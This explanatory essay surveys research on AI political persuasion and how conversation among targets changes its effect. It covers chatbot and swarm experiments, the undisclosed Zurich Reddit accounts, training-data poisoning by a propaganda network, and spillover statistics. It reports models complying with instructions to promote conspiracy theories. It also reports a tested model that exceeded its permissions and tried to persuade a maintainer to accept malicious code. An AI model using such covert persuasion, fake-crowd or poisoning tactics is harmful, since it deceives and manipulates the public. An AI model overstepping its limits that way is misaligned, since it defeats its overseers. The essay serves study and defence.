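In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign ads. The first experiment measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower state-resident rate at public colleges. Both chatbots and videos raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later.

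The researchers calculated the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the share of people reached who change their minds. They spent $199.74 on Facebook-style ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one message. Including computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation has a 5 percent chance of winning a lasting supporter, a supporter costs 3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay, lowered the cost to $48 per supporter. The estimate for ordinary YouTube ads was $100.

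The comparison favors the chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world, then used the lowest answer, 1 percent. They assumed the chatbot would keep 100 percent of its effect. At the experts' median answer of 14 percent, a YouTube ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs roughly seven to ten times as much.

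The chatbot is also hard to scale. The researchers ran an ad offering people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1 percent) typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to half of all American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

Models have since become better at persuading the people who talk to them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than campaign ads. But people still have to be willing to talk to a chatbot for it to persuade them.

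Neither step accounts for what happens after a voter is persuaded. If every two persuaded voters win over one friend, the cost per supporter falls from $74 to $49. If friends instead talk half of the persuaded voters out of their new view, the cost rises to $148. This threefold difference is about as large as many of the differences between persuaders that researchers work hard to measure.

### The midterms

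A growing number of campaigns tried AI texting before the American elections of November 2026. One candidate who used it was Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't want. He called the decision to use chatbots probably the most complicated of his campaign.

Most voters ignore political texts sent using AI, according to figures that Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells the service, gave in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He said that between 5 and 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. That is between 5 and 20 of every thousand people texted. If the effect on them five weeks later matched that in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the campaign would gain at most one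 lasting supporter per thousand people texted. Texts are cheap, so this could still be worth the money.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign that got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it. He argues that if those ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

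This is decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a modest one, because a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point gain for the losing side. Most of the money went on AI-made ads, which people watch rather than talk to, so we can learn little from the result about the long conversations in which AI models beat debaters. Nobody can compare the result with the same election without AI, either.

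### Why the gap isn't evidence about talk

Tadepalli calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, agree to long conversations full of information, and treat the AI model as a trustworthy source by default. He also suspects that people who sign up don't hold their views very strongly. Chen and colleagues saw some support for this kind of worry in their transcripts, where people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the ads. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence against it, as 48 percent of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model. However, people can oppose a policy without caring much about it.

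Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult part. The political scientist Ethan Porter, in remarks reprinted by Smithsonian magazine, also expects that getting people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments will be very hard. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add that most research requires participants to see the outreach, so it doesn't measure whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

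These explanations concern whether a target listens, and how willingly, and they probably account for most of the gap. If 98 people in 100 never answer the chatbot, few people have anything to discuss, so their friends can neither protect them from its message nor spread it. The midterms therefore don't show that talk protects voters, and neither did the low ratings of OpenAI's covert operations. If campaigns find a way to get attention, for example by putting their arguments into an assistant that people already use, talk among voters could matter a great deal, but these tests don't provide an estimate of its effect.

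Friends could warn each other that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, it made no detectable difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), based on an experiment in the UK in July 2026, reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduces its effect. A researcher or a law can supply that disclosure, and so can a cousin who says that the chatbot texting them works for the candidate. The standard test leaves out warnings from people the participant knows.

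### Would people pass it on?

Researchers can ask people what they would tell a group without putting them in one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

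In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance, so by the usual measure the truth had no clear advantage.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. The table shows the results for each model when it was told to promote the theory.

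| Model | Change in belief (points) | Change in share of people who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23 | +9 |
| Grok 4 | +21 | +9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16 | +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14 | −21 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instructions and argued against the theories. The other three models raised belief in the theories a good deal, but none of their increases in willingness to post was statistically significant. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points on average across the models, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.

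When the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed the posts about three times as much as arguing for it. In the full sample the ratio was 28, but much of that reflects GPT-5.2's refusals. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. On average, arguing against a theory made people less willing to post in its favour even when it hadn't reduced their belief.

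Two persuaders with the same direct effect can therefore have different spillovers. If one chatbot makes a hundred people believe that the moon landing was fake and another makes a hundred people doubt it, the doubters may talk about it more with their friends. A test that ends when participants rate their opinions a second time would give both chatbots the same score.

People who keep a false belief to themselves also miss the chance to have it corrected. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the misleading model then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. A friend who hears about the belief might rebut some of the claims too, though probably less thoroughly.

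The asymmetry may not hold for other messages. People risk ridicule when they post about a conspiracy theory in public, but almost nothing when they tell one old friend that a candidate seems decent. Members of the Wincapita investment club happily recommended it because they thought they were helping their friends. The apparent source can also matter. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment where people were more willing to share arguments against their own side when they thought AI had written them, perhaps because a machine seems less likely to have an agenda.

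A persuader can also mislead people with true statements, which a friend can't refute. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them. But it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone who checks such a fact with a friend will learn that it is true, and the friend can help only if he knows the missing context.

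### What developers and governments test for

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion risk. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangers the company tracked in new models. OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion, but Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on how persuasive raters found the model's messages, which rarely matches how much the messages change minds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through rules for its models and users, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Its reports on covert operations come from such investigations.

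In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a capability that could call for extra safeguards if a model became good enough at it. The company measures this capability with experiments such as those by Akbulut and colleagues, who work there, in which each participant interacts with one chatbot, separately from other participants.

In the European Union, the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies that sign its safety chapter must assess. It defines this risk partly as the targeting of large populations. Companies can choose among several kinds of evaluation, including simulations and studies with people. The code allows tests on people who can talk to each other but doesn't require them, and neither did the 2025 frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company can therefore assess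 a risk to large populations using results from people tested separately.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which supported Hackenburg's study, has a team that studies AI persuasion. According to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years. In its contest between AI models and debaters, the team paired each participant with a single persuader.

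The institute also describes an incident from its own testing in the summer of 2026. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt needs to convince only one person, so a one-to-one test comes close to the real situation, though even a maintainer can ask a colleague to look at the code first.

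## What changes when AI joins the conversation among targets?

A maintainer who asks a colleague to check some code gets a second opinion only if the colleague is a real person who doesn't work for the sender. Likewise, if a target compares notes with ten people online and the sender runs nine of them, she hears mostly what the sender wants her to hear. And if ten real friends all asked the same chatbot before they talked, they may have only the chatbot's answer to share.

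### A crowd with one author

To create fake peers, the Internet Research Agency had to pay people to pose as Americans, and each person could keep up only so many conversations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI removes this limit. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

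Such a swarm could put accounts into largely unrelated communities, such as a parents' group and a motorists' forum. Each account would argue in the style of its group, and other accounts would like its posts. A reader would then see people with different politics reach the same conclusion, apparently on their own, and shift her view toward it. If she repeated the conclusion to friends, a real person would be spreading it along with the fake accounts. Even a careful reader would count one source many times, because she couldn't tell which opinions came from it.

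Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and his co-authors describe their claims about harm as conditional, and they expect the outcome to depend on how platforms work and how sceptical users become. A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), finds no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that teams of people and AI will come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility. The operations OpenAI has caught fit that description, but few people replied to their fake commenters, so they probably did little to create an impression of consensus.

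### Do people yield to a group they know is artificial?

The forecast assumes that several AI voices persuade better than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with 93 people. Each discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, which opposed the participant's view on one topic and shared it on the other. Everyone got the same arguments in the same order, with the agents taking turns in the larger groups, so any difference between groups should come from the number of voices.

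On a six-point scale, people who faced three opposing agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who faced a single agent moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did no better than three, and more participants rejected their arguments. But when the agents agreed with the participant, five made opinions more extreme than three did. Each condition had only about 30 people, and on one of the two topics the number of agents did not affect how far people moved towards them.

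Participants knew they were talking to AI. Three agents presenting the same list of arguments provide no more information than one, so people whose opinions shifted more with three agents were responding to the appearance of a group.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) kept the number of agents at three and varied how many disagreed with the participant. The 127 participants chatted with the agents in four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two supported the participant. In the last, the agents began with that same split, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

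On factual statements, participants' opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The clear result is for how far opinions moved in either direction, since some participants became surer of their original view. When the supporting agents changed sides one by one, participants ended up more confident than those who faced a lone opponent. Lee and Lee think growing agreement can feel like more evidence even when nobody has offered any.

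Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected that they were working together, and held on to their own views more firmly. A clumsy fake crowd can therefore backfire, though a sender could make a more convincing one.

A fake peer can also pretend to be a target. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI persuader urge 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For three quarters of them, the persuader also addressed an AI agent called Yuu. Yuu was sceptical at first, then either came to agree at the third of five turns or never did. Some participants chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand.

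The table compares each version with having no peer. The figures are calculated from the differences that Sasaki and Inaba report, on a five-point scale.

| What Yuu did | Attitude change compared with no peer |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then gave in | +0.27 |
| Gave in, without chatting first | −0.16 |
| Chatted first, never gave in | −0.36 |

Only the last difference is too large to put down to chance. The paper stresses that a peer who gave in worked much better than one who held out, but neither version of the convinced Yuu clearly did better than having no Yuu. Participants accepted the persuader's advice more readily at the moment Yuu gave in. Before that, they had been less receptive than people who faced the persuader alone, so part of the increase only made up for the doubts Yuu had raised.

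A staged convert helped this sender little, but one sceptical companion made her much less persuasive. That fits the older experiments in which a single dissenter made people less likely to go along with a majority. It also suggests that a sender has more to gain from keeping real sceptics out of a conversation than from adding fake converts. However, a diet is a mild cause, and a convert who agreed from the start might have been more effective.

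### Thirty-four hidden accounts

Those participants all knew which speakers were AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts that posed as ordinary users on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

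The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that two versions of the AI earned deltas for 17 and 18 percent of their comments. A third, trained to imitate successful comments on the forum, earned them for 9 percent. Human commenters earned them for 3 percent. The draft leaves out more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts had answered because those posts had since been deleted, and it's hard to know how including them would have changed the rates. After an outcry, the researchers apologised and said they would not publish the results, as Research Live reported in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

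Many of the accounts claimed personal experience, which a peer can have but a chatbot lacks. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or background. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

According to the draft, forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The moderators wrote in their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that they learned of the experiment from the researchers. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The people who had argued with these accounts since November therefore found out up to five months later, and only because the researchers disclosed the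 experiment.

Reddit itself did better than its users at spotting the accounts. It removed 21 of the 34, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, which notes some confusion about the order of events. The researchers' list already included removed accounts, so Reddit caught at least some of them before the moderators knew about the experiment. But Reddit had not learned what connected the accounts. Its chief legal officer said the company was unaware of the experiment until it had ended, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

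The users' silence is weaker evidence than it looks because the forum's rules discouraged them from speaking up. In their announcement, the moderators had to assure people that discussing the fake accounts there would not break Rule 3. A user who suspected a fake account in January might have thought it safer to say nothing.

A forum rule against publicly accusing others of being bots protects real users from insults. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) cites research on Twitter in which people increasingly used the word "bot" to discredit their opponents. But the rule also stops users from discovering that several of them suspect the same account. The study analyzed requests to a tool that estimates whether an account is automated, and found that suspicions shared by many independent checkers were more reliable than those of a single one. Private reports to a moderator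 who counts them could protect users from insults while still showing when several people suspect the same account.

The experiment provides little evidence about fabricated consensus. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so two of the accounts rarely appeared in the same discussion, let alone supported each other. It does show that AI accounts acting alone could pass as peers for months in a forum where people argue carefully and at length.

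It also hurt the forum's real members. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, they lose some of the benefit of comparing notes, even when everyone present is human. Schroeder and colleagues think some senders might welcome being exposed because it weakens this trust.

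### How many agents change what a group agrees on?

AI agents can also influence a group without trying to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 24 players, some human and some AI, saw the same tangram, a figure made of simple geometric shapes. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired them at random. Each partner described the figure in one sentence, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for closer matches. They knew a partner might be an AI agent but not how many agents there were.

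| AI agents among the 24 players | Average similarity of the final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

A few AI agents helped people agree, while a moderate number made agreement harder. When agents were a large majority, the group agreed again, but on a different kind of description. The group with three agents settled on human descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in that group used the shared description but liked it less.

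The agents were all copies of one model, so their descriptions resembled each other from the first round, while people's differed widely at first. The agents also changed their wording less than people did, so a person who met several of them heard much the same description each time, as if the group had already agreed. With eight or more agents, people shifted more towards the agents' wording than the agents shifted towards theirs.

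There was only one group for each number of agents, so some of the ups and downs could reflect who happened to be in it. Two more groups of eight agents make the dip more credible. In one, the researchers told the agents to imitate their partners, and agreement was no better. In the other, they told the agents to stick to their own wording. Agreement was even lower, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. With eight copies of a weaker model, which couldn't keep its descriptions consistent, agreement was back at 0.73. The outcome therefore doesn't depend solely on the number of agents or on how firmly they stick to their own wording.

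The result does not show that people were persuaded. A person in the group with eighteen agents had an 18 in 23 chance of meeting an agent in any round, and he was paid to match his partner. He could write "triangle" for the money and still see a rabbit. Campaigns sometimes need only outward agreement, but beliefs may respond differently.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with a political topic. Participants in networks of 25 chose and revised statements on a polarising issue over eight rounds. Networks that were half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI ones. The researchers call this result preliminary. Together with the tangram game, it suggests that no particular share of AI agents always unites or divides a group, and that the effect depends on what the group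 is doing.

### Ten friends, one chatbot

A chatbot can influence a group without being planted in it if the members all consult it. Suppose five friends each check a rumour separately, and each has an 80 percent chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 94 percent of the time, and all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they instead all ask one chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the majority will be right 80 percent of the time. In the remaining one case in five, all five will agree on the wrong answer, and each can truthfully tell the others that she checked.

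The real risk lies somewhere in between, because a chatbot's answer can vary with the wording of the question. How well a chatbot protects a group therefore depends on both its average accuracy and how often the people who ask it go wrong on the same questions. A less accurate friend who makes different mistakes may add more to the conversation than another person who uses the same chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that text from one model varies less than text from many people. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions and compared the results with what people had written. On a measure of similarity between comments in a discussion, human comments averaged 0.23 and AI comments 0.54. Giving each agent a different personality, based on real users, lowered the AI average only to 0.46. Similar wording is what one would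 expect if many comments came from a single source, but it doesn't prove that they share the same mistakes.

What people hear from a chatbot also affects their later conversations. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot, which in some cases expressed its own opinions. The opinionated chatbots changed participants' stances and how they then talked to their partner. The partner may not have realized how much of what they heard came from a chatbot.

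A sender could exploit this by influencing the chatbot instead of its users. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Analysts suspect the articles are meant for the programs that collect training text for AI models. If that worked, ten friends who checked a story with a chatbot would all find it confirmed. A company that runs a chatbot can do this more directly by instructing it to argue for something, as in the eight-week hidden-agenda experiment.

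Asking different chatbots should help, because they don't always behave alike. For example, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. But different models are trained on much of the same text, so when two of them agree, their answers are not fully independent evidence.

### The objection nobody had raised

AI can also add arguments that are missing from a group's discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether to use AI in health care. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it picked an argument that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

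In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot raised 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average was 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator and 15.4 without it. The bot's role mattered more than whether it was openly labelled as AI, which made no significant difference. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, it increased the number of arguments each person used in the first experiment but not in the second.

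The version of this moderator bot that disclosed it was AI worked about as well as any of the disguised versions. Chakraborty and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 221 students and nine online discussions. Adding AI agents cut the share of participants who got no reply from 63 percent to between 21 and 27 percent. The students' contributions also became more varied, although the agents' contributions were not especially varied. Perhaps people are more willing to explore an idea when they get a reply.

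Neither study tested whether a wider range of arguments protects people from a sender. Vuk and colleagues counted arguments but didn't check whether anyone caught a falsehood. Their bot didn't make participation more even, and in the second experiment most groups with a bot felt the discussion represented people's views less well.

Whoever writes the list also has a good deal of power. The bot drew on 66 experts and supplied objections from several sides. A sender could give the same program a list of only her own arguments, and it would pose each one as a polite question when nobody had thought of an answer.

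A chatbot may be most useful to someone who has no group or is too ashamed to ask a friend. A woman under "digital arrest" could type a question to a chatbot without speaking, and it would only have to tell her that no such procedure exists. The mistakes it shares with other people's chatbots matter little here, because she would otherwise have no second opinion.

### Keeping a thousand stories straight

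Human liars who talk to many people have to remember what they told each of them. An AI sender could store every conversation and check each new promise against all the old ones. It could still promise the shopkeeper parking and the cyclist a bike lane, but on different streets, so the two would find no contradiction if they compared their texts.

Memory could also help a sender recover after targets have talked. When the cyclist reports what the shopkeeper heard, the AI system could look up its conversation with the shopkeeper and offer an explanation that fits what it told each of them.

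The definition of a swarm includes lasting memory and coordination, but none of the experiments described here tested whether an AI sender can keep its stories consistent when targets compare them. Song's agents and Lee's agents each spoke to one person in one sitting. The participants never met, so they could not have noticed contradictions between their conversations.

The Zurich accounts are the nearest thing to a test, and they seem to have managed without this kind of memory. The researchers say one version of their system received only the title and text of the post it was answering, so it couldn't have known what its account had claimed elsewhere. On average, each account posted about 20 comments that claimed an identity. An account might have claimed to be a nurse in one comment and a lawyer in another, and anyone could have read both on its profile. Nobody has published a count of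 such contradictions. If there were many, that would suggest people rarely check, even when the comments are public and one click away.

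## How could a test measure persuasion among people who talk?

An AI persuasion test could easily let its participants talk to each other, but the persuader's effect would then be harder to measure, because the usual way of calculating it assumes that participants don't influence one another.

A control group is a fair comparison only if nobody's answer depends on what someone else received. When one person's answer does depend on another's text, as when the shopkeeper shows his to a neighbour in the control group, statisticians call this interference.

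Interference can hide an effect almost completely when the two people being compared move in the same direction. If a phone call makes a woman 5 percentage points more likely to vote, and what she says over dinner makes her husband 4 points more likely, a researcher who compares the two will conclude that the call had an effect of only 1 point. If the call instead irritates her husband and he stays home, the comparison will overstate its effect. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) illustrates the problem with an experiment on 5,190 two-voter households in Birmingham, England, where campaigners phoned one voter in some of the households.

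### Outcomes that depend on other people

The remedy starts with writing down each person's outcome as something that depends on two things, her own treatment and everyone else's. Let Y(1, p) be the average opinion of people who got the message in a town where a share p of the residents got it. Y(0, p) is the average among people in the same town who didn't get it, and Y(0, 0) is the average in a town where nobody did. Then

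direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

spillover effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

total effect on a recipient = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0), which is the sum of the other two.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya that shows how much these effects can differ. Researchers picked villages at random and gave about $400 to half of the households in each. Three years later, recipient households were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours $188, and households in villages without the programme $217. The direct effect was therefore $47, the spillover −$29 and the total effect on a recipient $18. Average consumption was $6 a month lower in villages with the programme than in those without it, but a researcher who compared only recipients with their neighbours would have reported a gain of $47.

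An AI persuasion test on separate individuals measures Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), the effect on a person when almost nobody around her has heard from the persuader. If the test also keeps her from talking to anyone, it leaves out even the influence of friends who haven't heard from the persuader.

### When does a one-to-one test understate the sender?

A sender cares about the sum of all the changes she causes. Suppose she reaches T people and her message would shift each of them by d points if they never discussed it. Talk removes a share a of that shift. Each target also talks to k people the sender didn't reach, and shifts each of them by s points. The sum is

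T × [d(1 − a) + ks].

In an invented example, the sender reaches 100 people and the message shifts each by 10 points. Talk then removes half of that shift, but each target shifts three friends by 1 point apiece. The total is 100 × (5 + 3) = 800 points. The test on isolated people would have predicted 100 × 10 = 1,000, so it overstates the sender's effect. If each friend shifts by 2 points instead, the total is 1,100 and the same test understates the effect.

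In general, the one-to-one test understates the sender's effect when ks is greater than ad, that is, when she gains more from her targets' friends than she loses from talk. In this example, each friend has to shift by more than about 1.7 points. Talk can therefore leave the sender better off even if it halves the message's effect on everyone who receives it.

But equal sums may not be equally useful to her. In the first example, 100 targets each end up 5 points closer to her view and 300 friends each end up 1 point closer. The friends' shift would help a candidate in a tight race, but it probably wouldn't help a swindler, because a one-point shift rarely persuades anyone to hand over their savings.

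None of the letters has a fixed value. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment on campaign finance, a was close to 0 when people talked to readers of the same article and close to 1 when the groups were mixed. In a group whose members talk each other into a stronger view, a would be negative, and s would be negative if targets put their friends off. The formula also counts a friend once for each target they know, which is reasonable when targets are rare. If the mayoral candidate texts every fifth voter and everyone has ten friends, a voter who got no text has, on average, two friends who did. The second friend may have less effect than the first because the news is old, or more because it sounds like confirmation.

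### What housemates and Facebook friends pass on

The best measurements of spillover come from campaigns that urged people to vote. For *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), Nickerson sent canvassers to households with two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis before the 2002 primaries. They urged whoever answered the door to vote at some households and talked about recycling at others. The recycling households gave Nickerson a comparison group in which someone had also answered the door. This mattered because people who open the door to a stranger may differ from people who don't, and so may the people they live with.

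People who heard the appeal at the door were 9.8 percentage points more likely to vote. Their housemates, who hadn't come to the door, were about 6 points more likely to vote, so around 60 percent of the effect had passed from one to the other. Counting only the people who answered the door would have missed more than a third of the extra votes.

Some of those housemates may have overheard the canvassers. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017), in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, raised this objection and tried to avoid the problem by texting young Danes, since parents seldom read their adult children's phones. In their first experiment, a text raised turnout by 1.87 percentage points among recipients who shared a home. Turnout among the people they lived with rose by 0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.61, so the increase could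 easily have been chance. Across two elections, the researchers estimated that roughly 30 percent of the effect spilled over to others in the household, half of Nickerson's figure, but they couldn't rule out zero. They found no sign that the effect reached parents who lived elsewhere.

Friends online seem to matter too, if they are also friends offline. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw nothing. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues checked 6.3 million of these users against public voting records. The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the one without them made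 no difference.

A user's chance of voting rose by another 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who saw the reminder with faces. Close friends were the ten or so people each user interacted with most on the site. The user's other friends, about 139 of them, had no detectable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends.

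Aronow and colleagues object that this analysis of friends didn't properly account for direct effects. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with a corrected method. The direct effect was 0.24 points, or some 90,000 votes. Each of about five close friends added 0.10 points, so ks in the formula was 0.5 points, twice the direct effect, and came to another 180,000 votes. The formula's a doesn't need to be subtracted here, because these users could talk all day and the 0.24 points already include any loss from talking.

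I would still treat the two-to-one ratio with some caution. In both years 98 percent of users got the reminder, so among users with ten close friends, about 82 percent had all ten get it, and most of the others had nine. The researchers were in effect comparing users with ten reminded friends to users with nine. To get a figure for the whole country, they had to assume that the first friend to see a reminder matters as much as the tenth.

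A reminder to vote also gives people little to argue about. Their friends don't know any fact that would discredit it, so spillover is likely to be positive. A contested or dishonest message could do much worse. Aronow and colleagues describe one result about opinions, from Bond's 2018 analysis of a canvassing experiment meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Prejudice also fell among household members who hadn't answered the door.

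### Changing how many people hear it

If the effect on each target depends on how many of her friends are also targets, a researcher has to vary that number. Choosing individuals at random varies it too little. If half of a town gets the message and everyone has ten friends, only one person in 1,024 will have no friends who got it, and only one in 1,024 will have ten who did.

In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out an alternative known as two-stage randomisation. The researcher first randomly assigns the share of each group that will get the message, then randomly picks who gets it within each group. With sixty small towns, for example, a candidate might text nobody in twenty of them, one voter in a hundred in another twenty, and one voter in five in the remaining twenty.

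Comparing people who got no text in the one-in-five towns with people in the towns without texts shows the spillover. The more relevant comparison here is between recipients in the one-in-five towns and recipients in the one-in-a-hundred towns, who got the same text and differ only in how many people around them also got it. If the text works less well in the one-in-five towns, talk among targets loses the candidate votes, and if it works better there, talk gains votes.

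The method relies on people in different towns not influencing each other. Aronow and colleagues show in simulations that the estimates become biased when they do. Strangers in separate chat rooms meet this condition almost perfectly, but people in neighbouring towns may not.

Sinclair, McConnell and Green used such a design in Chicago in 2009, with about 70,000 people in neighbourhoods of at most fifteen households. They sent letters to all, half, one or none of the households in each neighbourhood. The letters disclosed whether someone in the household had voted before, which is an effective way to raise turnout. Aronow and colleagues report that recipients voted more, with some evidence that people they lived with did too, but none that the effect spread between households. The number of neighbours who got the letter made no visible difference, perhaps because few people show their neighbours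 a letter about their own voting record.

### What AI researchers have tried so far

At least two studies from 2026 combine a conversation with a chatbot and a conversation with people. In one, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, participants talked with a chatbot and then had a discussion with a human partner. Those whose chatbot had opposed their view trusted it less but changed their opinions more, and those whose chatbot had supported their view were more agreeable towards their partner. Because every participant went on to a discussion, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the discussion.

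*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. The researchers put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy by text, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and what an opponent might think, answering similar questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy at the start, just before the discussion and just after it.

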